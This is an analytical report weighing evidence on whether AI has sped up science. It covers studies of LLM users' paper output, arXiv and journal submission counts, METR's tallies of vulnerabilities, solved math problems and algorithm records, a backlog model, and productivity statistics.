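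The before-and-after test identifies adopters from their 2023 papers and compares their output in 2022 and 2024, so no slow baseline month enters the calculation. The same test on data from before ChatGPT found changes of −0.9 and 0.0 percent. That is reassuring, but anything else that raised these authors' output between 2022 and 2024 would also count as a gain. The earlier data also begin in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted research, so finding little change then doesn't guarantee that nothing else changed later.

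A further test, which did not rely on an adoption date, found that authors with more LLM-like abstracts in one quarter posted more papers in the next. Another test held the number of flagged papers fixed. Flagging the most LLM-like 0.2 percent of papers gave a gain 15.3 percent larger than flagging the least LLM-like 0.2 percent.

The two teams' numbers agree better than their titles suggest. Renault and colleagues' random flags gave a gain of 0.16 at a rate of 10 percent and 0.31 at 20 percent, so a rate of 14.7 percent should give about 0.23. Subtracting that from the 0.36 in their replication leaves 0.13, close to the 0.119 that Kusumegi and colleagues found. By this calculation, nearly two-thirds of the original arXiv estimate could be an artefact.

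LLM use is still associated with perhaps 7 to 20 percent more papers on arXiv, but continuing to cite 36 percent as the effect of LLMs would be a mistake. Nobody in the exchange has redone these calculations for bioRxiv and SSRN, so the higher figures for those sites also need caution.

Even the smaller association may not be causal. A researcher with three manuscripts to finish has reason to try ChatGPT that month, and would post more papers in the following months with or without it. None of the new tests rules this out, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they claim no causal effect.

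Other studies from this period have much the same weakness. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, describes one that also inferred LLM use from the text and linked adoption to 15 percent higher productivity in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. The gain may have grown because the tools improved, but later adopters may also differ from earlier ones. The review concludes that researchers haven't yet established how much of the relationship is causal.

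All of this evidence predates agents. The tools of late 2026 could have a much larger effect, but the same methods would have trouble measuring it, because a detector trained on the words GPT-3.5 overused may miss text from later models.

### Polished writing no longer signals quality

The dispute doesn't affect another finding by Kusumegi and colleagues, which may matter more for how science works. Reviewers have long treated complex, fluent prose as a rough sign of careful research. Among papers without signs of LLM use, journals and conferences were still more likely to publish those with more complex writing.

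Among papers with signs of LLM use, the relationship reversed, and those with the most complex writing were the least likely to be published. The writing in these papers was also more complex on average. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by sentence and word length, and found the same reversal for promotional language.

Publication is a slow and imperfect measure of quality, and many preprints from 2023 and 2024 had little time to reach a journal before the data ended in June 2024. To check the result, the team looked at 28,000 public referee reports on 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference, and the referees' scores showed the same pattern.

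The obvious explanation is that authors used to need some command of a subject to write about it fluently, and now they don't. An editor who used to reject a weak paper after one page may now have to read all of it. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that busy editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the researchers outside English-speaking countries whom LLMs seem to help most. AI reviewers could do some of the screening, but how well that would work on a large scale is uncertain.

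Counting the extra papers leaves out the work of reviewing them. If each adopter posts 10 percent more papers and each paper takes longer to judge, reviewers, who were already short of time, have more work to do.

### Larger gains from older kinds of AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in 2026, reports a much larger gain. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career researchers who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

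These figures mostly cover AI methods other than LLMs. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers whose titles or abstracts describe an AI method, and it performed well when checked against experts' labels. A chemist who has ChatGPT write her code isn't counted as using AI unless her title or abstract mentions it. Most of the data come from the eras of conventional machine learning (up to 2014) and deep learning (2015 to 2022). Common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and the neural networks used to analyse images. LLMs are also among the most frequent methods, but Hao and colleagues call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary.

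Comparing AI users with everyone else has a problem similar to that of the first-flag method. Only 0.75 percent of the papers use AI. If these papers were distributed at random, a scientist with 5 papers would have a 4 percent chance of having written at least one, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance. More prolific scientists would therefore be more likely to be counted as AI users, even if AI did not increase their output.

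Hao and colleagues partly address this by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar, and the advantage remains, but they acknowledge that they can't fully identify a causal link. Well-funded groups with large datasets were probably both more productive and better able to use machine learning, so the threefold difference is far too large to be a good estimate of the speedup.

### Whether AI narrows science

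Hao and colleagues also found signs that AI concentrates research on fewer subjects. They used software to place papers in an abstract space, with similar papers close together, and measured the distance that samples of papers spanned. Samples of AI papers spanned a distance 4.63 percent shorter than samples of other papers. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, which makes sense because machine learning needs data.

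Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. For AI work, this happened 22 percent less often. They describe this as "lonely crowds" of researchers around popular topics, who may duplicate each other's work without noticing.

In their abstract, Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63 percent and scientists' engagement with one another by 22 percent. This claim goes further than their measurements, which compare AI papers with other papers and don't show that either fell across science as a whole. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so any overall decline could hardly have been large.

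Another, less worrying explanation for the 22 percent is that a paper introducing a useful tool attracts citations from people in unrelated fields, who have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, Hao and colleagues found that papers citing AI work covered a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than papers citing other work.

Other evidence points towards broader research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM adopters were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were on average more than four months newer and slightly less cited. AI search tools may broaden research by finding obscure books, even if machine-learning methods that need large datasets narrow it.

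In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that research broadened even with an older kind of AI tool. After AlphaFold released its predicted protein shapes, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, so researchers no longer had to work only where data were plentiful. Hill and Stein have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

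They also found that the overall rate at which laboratories determine structures by experiment has hardly changed. This seems at odds with the Innovation Growth Lab's estimate of a large gain among AlphaFold users. Perhaps a selection effect inflated that estimate, or the users gained while others did less. Either way, a large gain among a tool's users need not raise a field's total output.

### Has the total number of papers jumped?

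In his June 2026 analysis, Brand looked for an acceleration in arXiv's records of the past 20 years and in the full text of about 70,000 papers. He found one clear surge, in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, where the number of papers has more than quadrupled in recent years. The most visible effect of LLMs on the number of papers so far is an increase in papers about LLMs. Other fields accelerated slightly on average, and mostly only recently.

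The number of papers per active author has grown smoothly, with no jump after ChatGPT appeared. Among people who were already posting before 2020, the number of papers carrying each person's name rose sharply. But that increase disappears when Brand divides credit for each paper among its authors, so it comes from larger teams.

If three scientists who each write two papers a year start adding each other as co-authors, each will be listed on six papers a year instead of two, but the three will still produce six in total. In a study that counts papers by author, as Kusumegi and colleagues do, this could look like higher productivity if it was more common among LLM users.

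Brand checked whether individual papers have become richer, and found no clear change in how many figures, tables or theorems they contain. More papers now link to a repository of their code, but that trend began before ChatGPT and hasn't visibly sped up since.

Brand's most original test looked for a decline in mathematical errors. He had agents running GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs from papers of different years. The agents make mistakes too, but that matters less than it might seem because the test only measures whether the errors an AI can catch have become rarer. If many authors now had an AI check their proofs before posting them, such errors should have declined. But they were, if anything, more common in 2025 than in earlier years, and the increase included simple algebra slips. Brand doesn't blame LLMs for the errors. He thinks it's more likely that many authors still weren't using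 AI to check their work.

The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, whose *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* partly inspired Brand's analysis, asks whether growth in the number of papers has sped up. That is the right test because the number was rising long before AI. The last column in the table shows how far two years of faster growth would lift the number of new papers above the old trend.

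| Source of papers | Growth per year, 2022–2024 | Growth per year, 2024–2026 | New papers above the old trend after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% | 9% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% | None |
| National Bureau of Economic Research | 5% | 9% | 8% |

An extra 8 or 9 percent is a real but modest change, and many things besides AI could have caused it. Machine learning showed no acceleration, which is more surprising because its researchers were among the first to use these tools. Computing power may already have been limiting their work.

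SSRN might be an exception. Goldsmith-Pinkham estimated from a handful of archived web pages that its total stock of economics and finance papers had been growing by about 5 percent a year and recently grew by about 10 percent. That would mean new papers were arriving roughly twice as fast as before. He considers this the least reliable of his sources, and SSRN's actual records would be very useful.

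These modest totals are consistent with the gains among individual LLM users. If 30 percent of authors adopted LLMs and posted 10 percent more papers as a result, the total would rise by 3 percent, which would be hard to notice in a field that normally grows by 10 percent a year. An effect large enough to compress decades of research into years would be obvious in the totals, unless scientists put more results into each paper instead of publishing more papers.

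### Surges that come from the counting

Some reports of a surge come from a mistake with dates. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, counted 1,192 papers in arXiv's theoretical high-energy physics section for December 2025, compared with 780 a year earlier. His counts for January and early February 2026 showed similar jumps, and he wondered whether AI was writing the papers.

Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had an AI agent check the numbers. It reproduced all but one of them almost immediately, but Chang noticed that the search had dated papers by their most recent version. When an author revises a December paper in March, this kind of search counts it in March. Older papers have had more time to move to later months, so recent months always look unusually full. Fowlie showed with a simulation that a steady flow of papers produces the same apparent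 surge. Goldsmith-Pinkham gives the same warning and uses the original dates in his own counts.

Journal submissions have risen faster than preprints. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), journals with more than 1,500 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 20 percent more in the first quarter of 2026, while those with fewer than 15 received 81 percent more. Some authors are surely sending poor AI-written papers to journals that reject little, but part of the difference would arise without AI. A journal can fall below 15 submissions because it had an unlucky quarter, and such journals tend to recover in the next one.

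The 20 percent rise at the largest journals is harder to explain this way. But researchers can submit the same paper to one journal after another, so submissions can grow much faster than research does.

Screening also affects the totals. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who post unchecked LLM output on arXiv, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension. The rule is a response to a growing number of AI-generated submissions. If it works, the number of papers on arXiv will understate how many people have tried to post, and a fall in the count could result from better filtering rather than less research.

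### More papers, but perhaps not more progress

Even a reliable rise in the number of papers might be weak evidence of faster discovery. In the July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish *production*, the output of papers, from *progress*, the growth of understanding. For example, geologists once thought that mountains formed because the Earth was cooling. More papers on cooling, however many, would have taught them less than the discovery that continents move.

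The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress has been steady or slowing. No single measure of progress is reliable, so they rely on several that point in the same direction:

- Park and colleagues found that "disruptive" work makes up a shrinking share of papers and patents.
- Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles, as a sign of new ideas, and found that their number stopped growing in the early 2000s.
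- Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries, and they rated those of the 1980s about as highly as those of the 1910s, although science had far more money and people by then.
- Clancy found that 90 percent of the discoveries honoured in 1970 had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with 50 percent in 2015.
- Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the progress achieved per unit of research effort, had fallen in semiconductors, farming and medicine.

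Park and colleagues' result is the most famous and the most disputed. They measure how disruptive a work is by checking whether the later papers that cite it also cite the older papers it built on. If they don't, the work seems to have replaced what came before and counts as disruptive. If they do, it counts as an addition to existing knowledge.

Citation habits can distort this measure. Scientists now tend to cite more references, so they are more likely to cite both a work and its predecessors, even if the work was revolutionary. Incomplete records cause a similar problem. When a database lacks an old paper's reference list, it can't show that later papers cite the same references, so the old paper looks disruptive. Disruption would then appear to decline as records improve. The measure also misses some obvious breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that AlphaFold doesn't count as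 disruptive.

In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, a reader cited a paper that attributes Park and colleagues' result to a bug in their plotting software. The reply, apparently from the essay's writers, describes Park and colleagues' defence as "broadly convincing" but the finding of a decline as preliminary. That seems fair. The case for a slowdown doesn't depend on Park and colleagues' measure, and using it as a baseline for judging whether AI has changed anything would be unwise.

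Some of the other measures also have problems. For example, Nobel committees may be taking longer to honour discoveries because there is a queue of deserving ones. Bloom and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they measure things like crop yields and the number of transistors on a chip, but their finding concerns progress *per researcher*. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is less clear whether total progress has slowed.

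That distinction matters because many optimists also accept that progress per researcher has fallen. MacAskill and Moorhouse included this decline in their equation. They see the remedy as far more research effort, which AI could supply.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ideas are running out, since new tools keep opening new fields. They suspect that the overproduction of papers is part of the cause. When thousands of papers appear each year, scientists can't read them all and fall back on the well-known ones. Chu and Evans found evidence of this in very large fields, where the most-cited papers stay on top and new work rarely joins them. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, which discourages projects that might take years and produce only one.

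If that is right, AI that produces more papers could slow science down. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. But the evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from comparing large fields with small ones, and large fields may also be older, with their main ideas already settled. The argument is weakest where results are easy to check, because a computer can verify a proof in Lean without anyone having to read it.

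Their warning about errors is better supported. In their own reviews, they found mistakes in the use of conventional machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Roberts and colleagues examined over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Other scientists can lose months building on a flawed paper, so the number of papers can rise while the number of useful results falls.

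AI could also catch such errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe several projects that try to do so. Brand's proofs suggest there is much room for improvement. His agents found the mistakes using commercial models that any of the authors could have used before posting, at least for papers written in 2026.

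## Counting discoveries directly

METR has tried to count discoveries instead of papers. In August 2026 it gathered every dated record of discoveries it could find, including reports of security flaws, lists of famous open problems and records for fast algorithms. It then checked each one for a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of growth.

### How METR looked for a break

METR took January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might have become visible. It counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, because people often don't say what tools they used. Microsoft disclosed 1,927 vulnerabilities between January and 11 August 2026, about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. Only 26 of those entries mention AI, so a count of AI-credited discoveries would have missed nearly all of the increase.

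The drawback is that the count can also rise for other reasons, such as a company deciding to disclose more of the flaws it finds. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain despite its checks. Seven or eight months of data can show that a series has jumped, but not that it will keep growing faster.

### Security flaws rose fastest

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. The last column of the table scales each 2026 count up to a full year.

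| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encrypts internet traffic) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (transfers data between computers) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. For cURL, 15 of the 36 reports contain some sign that AI was used, but in 14 of those the only sign is that the finder works for an AI security company.

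Many of the new flaws are minor, and in most of METR's sources the number of serious flaws grew more slowly than the total. cURL is an exception. Its flaws above low severity rose from 2 of 9 in 2025 to 14 of 36 in the first half of 2026.

The security company VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 was 45 percent higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited was only 10 percent higher. Exploitation can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so part of this gap may close. The gap would also arise if most of the new flaws were of little use to attackers, or if programmers fixed them first, in which case the small rise in exploitation would partly be a sign of success.

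### Mathematics up to August

METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated too, but found this much harder to measure. Mathematicians posted 377 papers in arXiv's combinatorics section in January 2026, close to the 2025 average of 368 a month. In July they posted 743. Other areas of mathematics varied a lot, and METR warned that the number of papers can't be used to measure discoveries.

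Lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up years ago provide better evidence, since nobody chose those problems to suit AI. METR checked five such lists and found three results that AI contributed to in 2026. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates to 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). The other two, one of them a partial answer, came from a list of 100 problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year, so two or three in eight months could easily be chance.

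METR's tallies for the most famous lists of problems are now each too low by at least one. In August it counted one solved problem among the seven Millennium Prize Problems and no AI solutions on David Hilbert's 1900 list. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists and on Stephen Smale's. The proof is a remarkable result, but the lists are too short to provide a rate of discovery.

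Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, enough to measure the rate at which they are solved, but the recorded solution dates are unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main website between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years before the website was updated. METR redated the solutions using the years of the papers cited for them. It found a rise in 2024, which it can't explain, and another in 2026. The number of solutions attributed to AI rose sharply in 2026, but the earlier rise makes it harder to credit the later one entirely to AI.

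### Thirty-two of the top hundred

A count from December shows a much larger change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

At that pace, mathematicians and AI would resolve 64 of these problems in a year. That is about 70 times the earlier average, which was less than one a year, and 16 times the best previous year.

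An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, supports the low baseline. It recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and resolved. Notable conjectures seemed to have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were posed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.7% of open problems each year. AI Impacts warns of several biases, and an obvious one is that a conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes famous.

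Counting mentions has the advantage that thousands of mathematicians produced the ranking without meaning to, mostly before AI could solve anything on it. It still has weaknesses:

- Mentions measure fame and usefulness as well as importance. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because their theorems assume it, while an important question without a well-known name is hard to search for.
- Problems solved in the 1990s have had fewer years to collect mentions as open problems. Some may have dropped out of the top 100, which would make the old rate look too low.
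- AI companies want to solve famous problems, so the top 100 probably received far more attention than ordinary research questions did. The acceleration across mathematics as a whole is likely to be smaller.
- Every problem counts once, whether it took a new theory or a single counterexample.

None of these comes close to explaining the jump. Even if the ranking had missed two-thirds of the earlier solutions, the old average would still be under three a year.

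A ranking made differently also shows a large effect. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), LLMs judged which of two problems was more important, over many pairs. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these included proofs for 90 of the 500. ProofAtlas stresses that its ranking isn't an expert consensus, and LLMs might favour the sort of problem they know well. But it would be strange for two such different rankings to be wrong in the same direction by so much.

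djbinder found no support for the objection that these results only show AI is good at finding counterexamples, which a fast computer can search for. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release.

### Algorithm records, and the one that fell

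METR's third group of series covers algorithms and other optimizations, where progress means doing the same job faster or better. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series it examined in this group.

Stockfish, a free chess program, is probably the best-measured case. Volunteers run 20,000 games between each new version and a fixed opponent on the same machine, so better hardware can't affect the score. The program has gained around 50 points a year since 2013 on the scale used to rate chess players, and that rate didn't change in 2026. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as scheduling flights, became 13, 9, 13 and 1 percent faster in its last four yearly releases. Its 2026 release hadn't come out when METR looked.

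nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is harder to read. Contestants made little progress from January to August 2025 but have made regular progress since. Five of the improvements credit AI, and they account for a fairly small part of the total. METR points out that contestants may also have used AI without mentioning it.

The series for matrix multiplication looked flattest in August but has since changed completely. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes roughly n^ω operations for large n, and theorists try to find the smallest possible ω. The school method gives 3. Theorists had reached 2.3755 by 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered the record only from 2.3737 to 2.3713.

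OpenAI's October release lowered ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to 9/4, or 2.25. The drop was about 50 times as large as the previous six improvements combined. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists this result alongside faster methods for multiplying large integers and for computing Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, so the series can't improve further (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

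METR's finding of no acceleration therefore no longer holds for the theory of algorithms, though it may well still hold for working software. For grids of 10,000 × 10,000 numbers, the new exponent implies about a third as many operations as the old one, but that ignores the method's fixed overhead, which can be enormous for algorithms of this kind. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He notes that the new running time for Fourier transforms replaces log n with log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999.

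### Why some fields moved and others didn't

METR offers four possible explanations for the uneven pattern. People may have spent more on AI in some fields, some fields may be harder for AI, companies may keep some discoveries secret, or some series may be too poorly measured to show a change. METR hasn't tested these explanations against each other, but the series provide evidence against two of them.

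Poor data doesn't explain which series are flat. It would tend to hide an acceleration, but the chess program Stockfish has excellent data and shows none, while the Erdős problems in mathematics show a rise despite bad dates. Better dates would help measure that rise.

Secrecy is a plausible reason why public records of research on AI itself show no acceleration. METR reports that Anthropic removed material from its outside assessment because publishing it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, which could hold back outsiders in contests like nanoGPT. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for the chess engine Stockfish, because volunteers develop it in public and nobody has an obvious reason to hide better chess moves. AI companies could test the secrecy explanation by releasing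 dated lists of their internal improvements after a year or two. If it is right, those lists should show an acceleration that is missing from the public records.

That leaves spending and difficulty, which are harder to separate. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, far more than anyone is likely to spend on chess software. Large companies also began to target mathematics. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said it had spent under $2,000 on each of ten results it announced on 1 August, but did not say how many other problems it had tried.

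OpenAI did disclose that number in October. Its model got results on 372 of about 4,000 problems and completely solved 63 percent of those, or about 234, which is one full solution for every 17 attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is less than a mathematician's salary for a few months. Some results must have cost much more. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

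Matrix multiplication suggests that spending, or at least attention, matters. The record had barely moved for decades, then fell as soon as a company used a strong model on thousands of problems at once. But the model was also new, so the problem may equally have been too hard for earlier models. nanoGPT suggests that spending is not the whole explanation. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek has remarked on how much computing people have already used on it with little result.

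Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one model the same budget for problems in every field. If it makes as much progress per dollar on chess software as on security flaws, people have just spent less on chess. If it makes much less, chess software is harder for the model or has less room for improvement.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a test of this kind for one field, mathematics. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

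The low score is consistent with the 32 solved problems in djbinder's count. AI companies can choose among thousands of problems, use unreleased models and spend much more than $300, and they mostly announce successes. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their test has a denominator of 68 problems, and a higher score on the same problems with the same budget would show that the models had improved. The test couldn't show whether spending or difficulty explains the gap between mathematics and chess, because it covers only mathematics.

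Difficulty can also change quickly. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued on 12 August that LLMs couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then be producing far more results. Eight weeks later, LLMs did produce a flood of results.

### A backlog or a lasting rise

A burst of discoveries could have two causes that look almost the same at first. AI may be working through a *backlog*, the stock of existing problems that a new tool can solve soon after it arrives, in which case the rate of discovery falls back once those problems are solved. Or AI may have raised the rate at which a field can make discoveries for as long as people keep using it. Only the lasting rise would support compressed progress.

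A small model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose people solve 2 problems a month in some field without AI. A new AI model then brings 400 old problems within reach. It can't solve them all on the first day, because somebody has to pose each one, pay for the attempts and check the answers. Each month AI solves 6 percent of the problems that are within reach and still open:

problems solved in a month = 2 + 0.06 × (problems within reach)

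Six percent a month comes to 31 percent in six months, close to the share that djbinder counted in the top 100.

In the backlog version, nothing replaces the solved problems, so the supply of 400 shrinks. In the lasting version, each month's work opens up 24 new problems that AI can solve, so the supply stays at 400. Both versions start with 26 problems solved a month.

The last two columns of the table assume that a better AI model arrives at the start of each year. Each new model brings another 400 old problems within reach in the backlog version and permanently raises the monthly rate by 12 in the lasting version.

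| Month | Backlog, one AI model | Lasting rise, one AI model | Backlog, new AI model each year | Lasting rise, new AI model each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 6 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| 12 | 14 | 26 | 14 | 26 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 37 | 38 |
| 24 | 8 | 26 | 20 | 38 |
| 25 | 7 | 26 | 43 | 50 |
| 36 | 5 | 26 | 23 | 50 |

After six months with a single AI model, the backlog version has produced 136 solutions and the lasting version 156. If discoveries arrived independently, chance alone would often move such a total by 12 or 13, so the two versions would be hard to tell apart. After a year the totals are 234 and 312, and the difference is clear. Real discoveries come in clumps because companies release many at once, so telling the versions apart would take longer.

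A new AI model reverses the decline in the backlog version. In month 13, just after a release, the two versions are nearly equal again, at 37 and 38. If better models arrived every few months, the backlog version would hardly have time to decline between releases, and its average could stay high for years. This is roughly the situation in late 2026. The July, August and October results came from different models, so the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about which version is right.

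A backlog of old problems that each new AI model enlarges could still produce a great deal of progress. That progress would last as long as AI models kept improving and enough worthwhile old problems remained.

The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 old open problems. If AI could get results on 9 percent of them, as OpenAI's model did with its 4,000, there would be more than 5,000 results. But many of the listed problems are minor, and the famous ones are being solved quickly. At most 68 of djbinder's top 100 are still open, and at the recent pace they would all be solved within about 13 months. Willison quotes a warning that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce.

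A fixed list of open problems can't reveal a lasting rise in discoveries, because the count of new solutions has to fall once the list runs out. The age of the solved problems would be more informative. If AI is only clearing a backlog, it will solve mostly old problems, and their share will shrink only when the supply does. A growing share of solutions would answer questions people or AI had posed in the past year or two if the rise were lasting, and many of those questions would come from earlier AI results.

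AI results have begun to prompt further work. OpenAI's October papers include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cite it and that a follow-up paper appeared within days. These few citations, most from the same release, don't show that new questions are appearing as fast as AI solves old ones. Nobody has yet published a count of AI-solved problems by age.

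Security flaws are a more obvious case of a backlog. OpenSSL's code is decades old, and each flaw in it needs finding only once. Programmers keep adding code with new flaws, so the reports won't stop. But if AI now finds most flaws soon after programmers introduce them, the number reported each year could eventually fall below its 2025 level.

### Whether a solved problem is the right thing to count

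On 11 September 2026, before the largest results of the autumn, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to treating solved problems as the goal. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

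The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had had them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution without any of this work and rush on to the next problem. The medallists fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could do the field more harm than good.

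If they are right, a solution in 2026 comes with less understanding than one in 1995 did, so the 70-fold rise in the count overstates how much faster mathematical knowledge is growing. Aaronson's account of the October release gives this some support. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". A day after the release, Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by anyone.

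In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives an example from his own work of how a theorem can matter less than the ideas around it. He writes that the real advance in one of his papers was a set of definitions, which he then used in other work and which appeared in a 700-page book. A count of solved problems would not include those definitions.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of what it means to understand a proof have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof no single mathematician can fully absorb. He says it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI produces, as it does with some human work. His employer builds such systems, but his account of the history is accurate.

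Some of the AI proofs also clearly contain ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". Despite her complaints, Moshkovitz thinks mathematicians have a lot to learn from the Unique Games proof. Aaronson expects that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could use them to do many new things, some of them practical.

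People can also come to understand an AI result quickly when an expert chooses to explain it. Three weeks after OpenAI's release, Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, which explains the result to other researchers and spells out the algorithm. There are hundreds of results and far fewer people able to explain them, so the gap between what AI has proved and what people understand will probably widen for some time.

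Solved problems are still worth counting because they have three strengths that papers and citations lack. A solution has a date, a computer can often check it, and mathematicians chose the problem before anyone knew which tool would solve it. A count of solved problems measures fairly well how much AI can do in a field where people can check a proposed result quickly and easily. It is a much poorer measure of the growth of human knowledge, and its results can't be generalized to fields such as biology, where checking an answer may take years.

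A count that also included expositions and simpler proofs would better reflect what the medallists value. Some mathematicians have started to reward that kind of work. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a 40-hour contest in which teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that after several thousand people signed a letter against it, the organisers and some of their critics agreed that teams would instead look for new proofs of old results whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand.

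## What national productivity statistics show

A proof or an invention raises productivity only when someone uses it to produce more from the same labor and equipment. National statistics measure productivity across the whole economy, so faster science is only one of many things that can affect them.

### How economists calculate TFP

Nobody can observe technological progress directly. Instead, statisticians estimate how much an economy produces and how much labour and capital it uses. TFP growth is what remains:

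TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

The weight α is capital's share of national income, roughly a third. If output and capital both grow by 3 percent and labour by 1.5 percent, the inputs account for 2 percentage points of output growth, one each from capital and labour. TFP growth is the remaining 1 point. The San Francisco Fed also adjusts the inputs for quality, so an hour of an experienced engineer's work counts as more labour than an hour of a trainee's.

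TFP is a remainder, so it includes any errors in the estimates used to calculate it. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, points out that even output per hour depends on separate estimates of spending, prices and hours, all of which agencies get wrong and later revise. TFP also requires an estimate of the capital stock.

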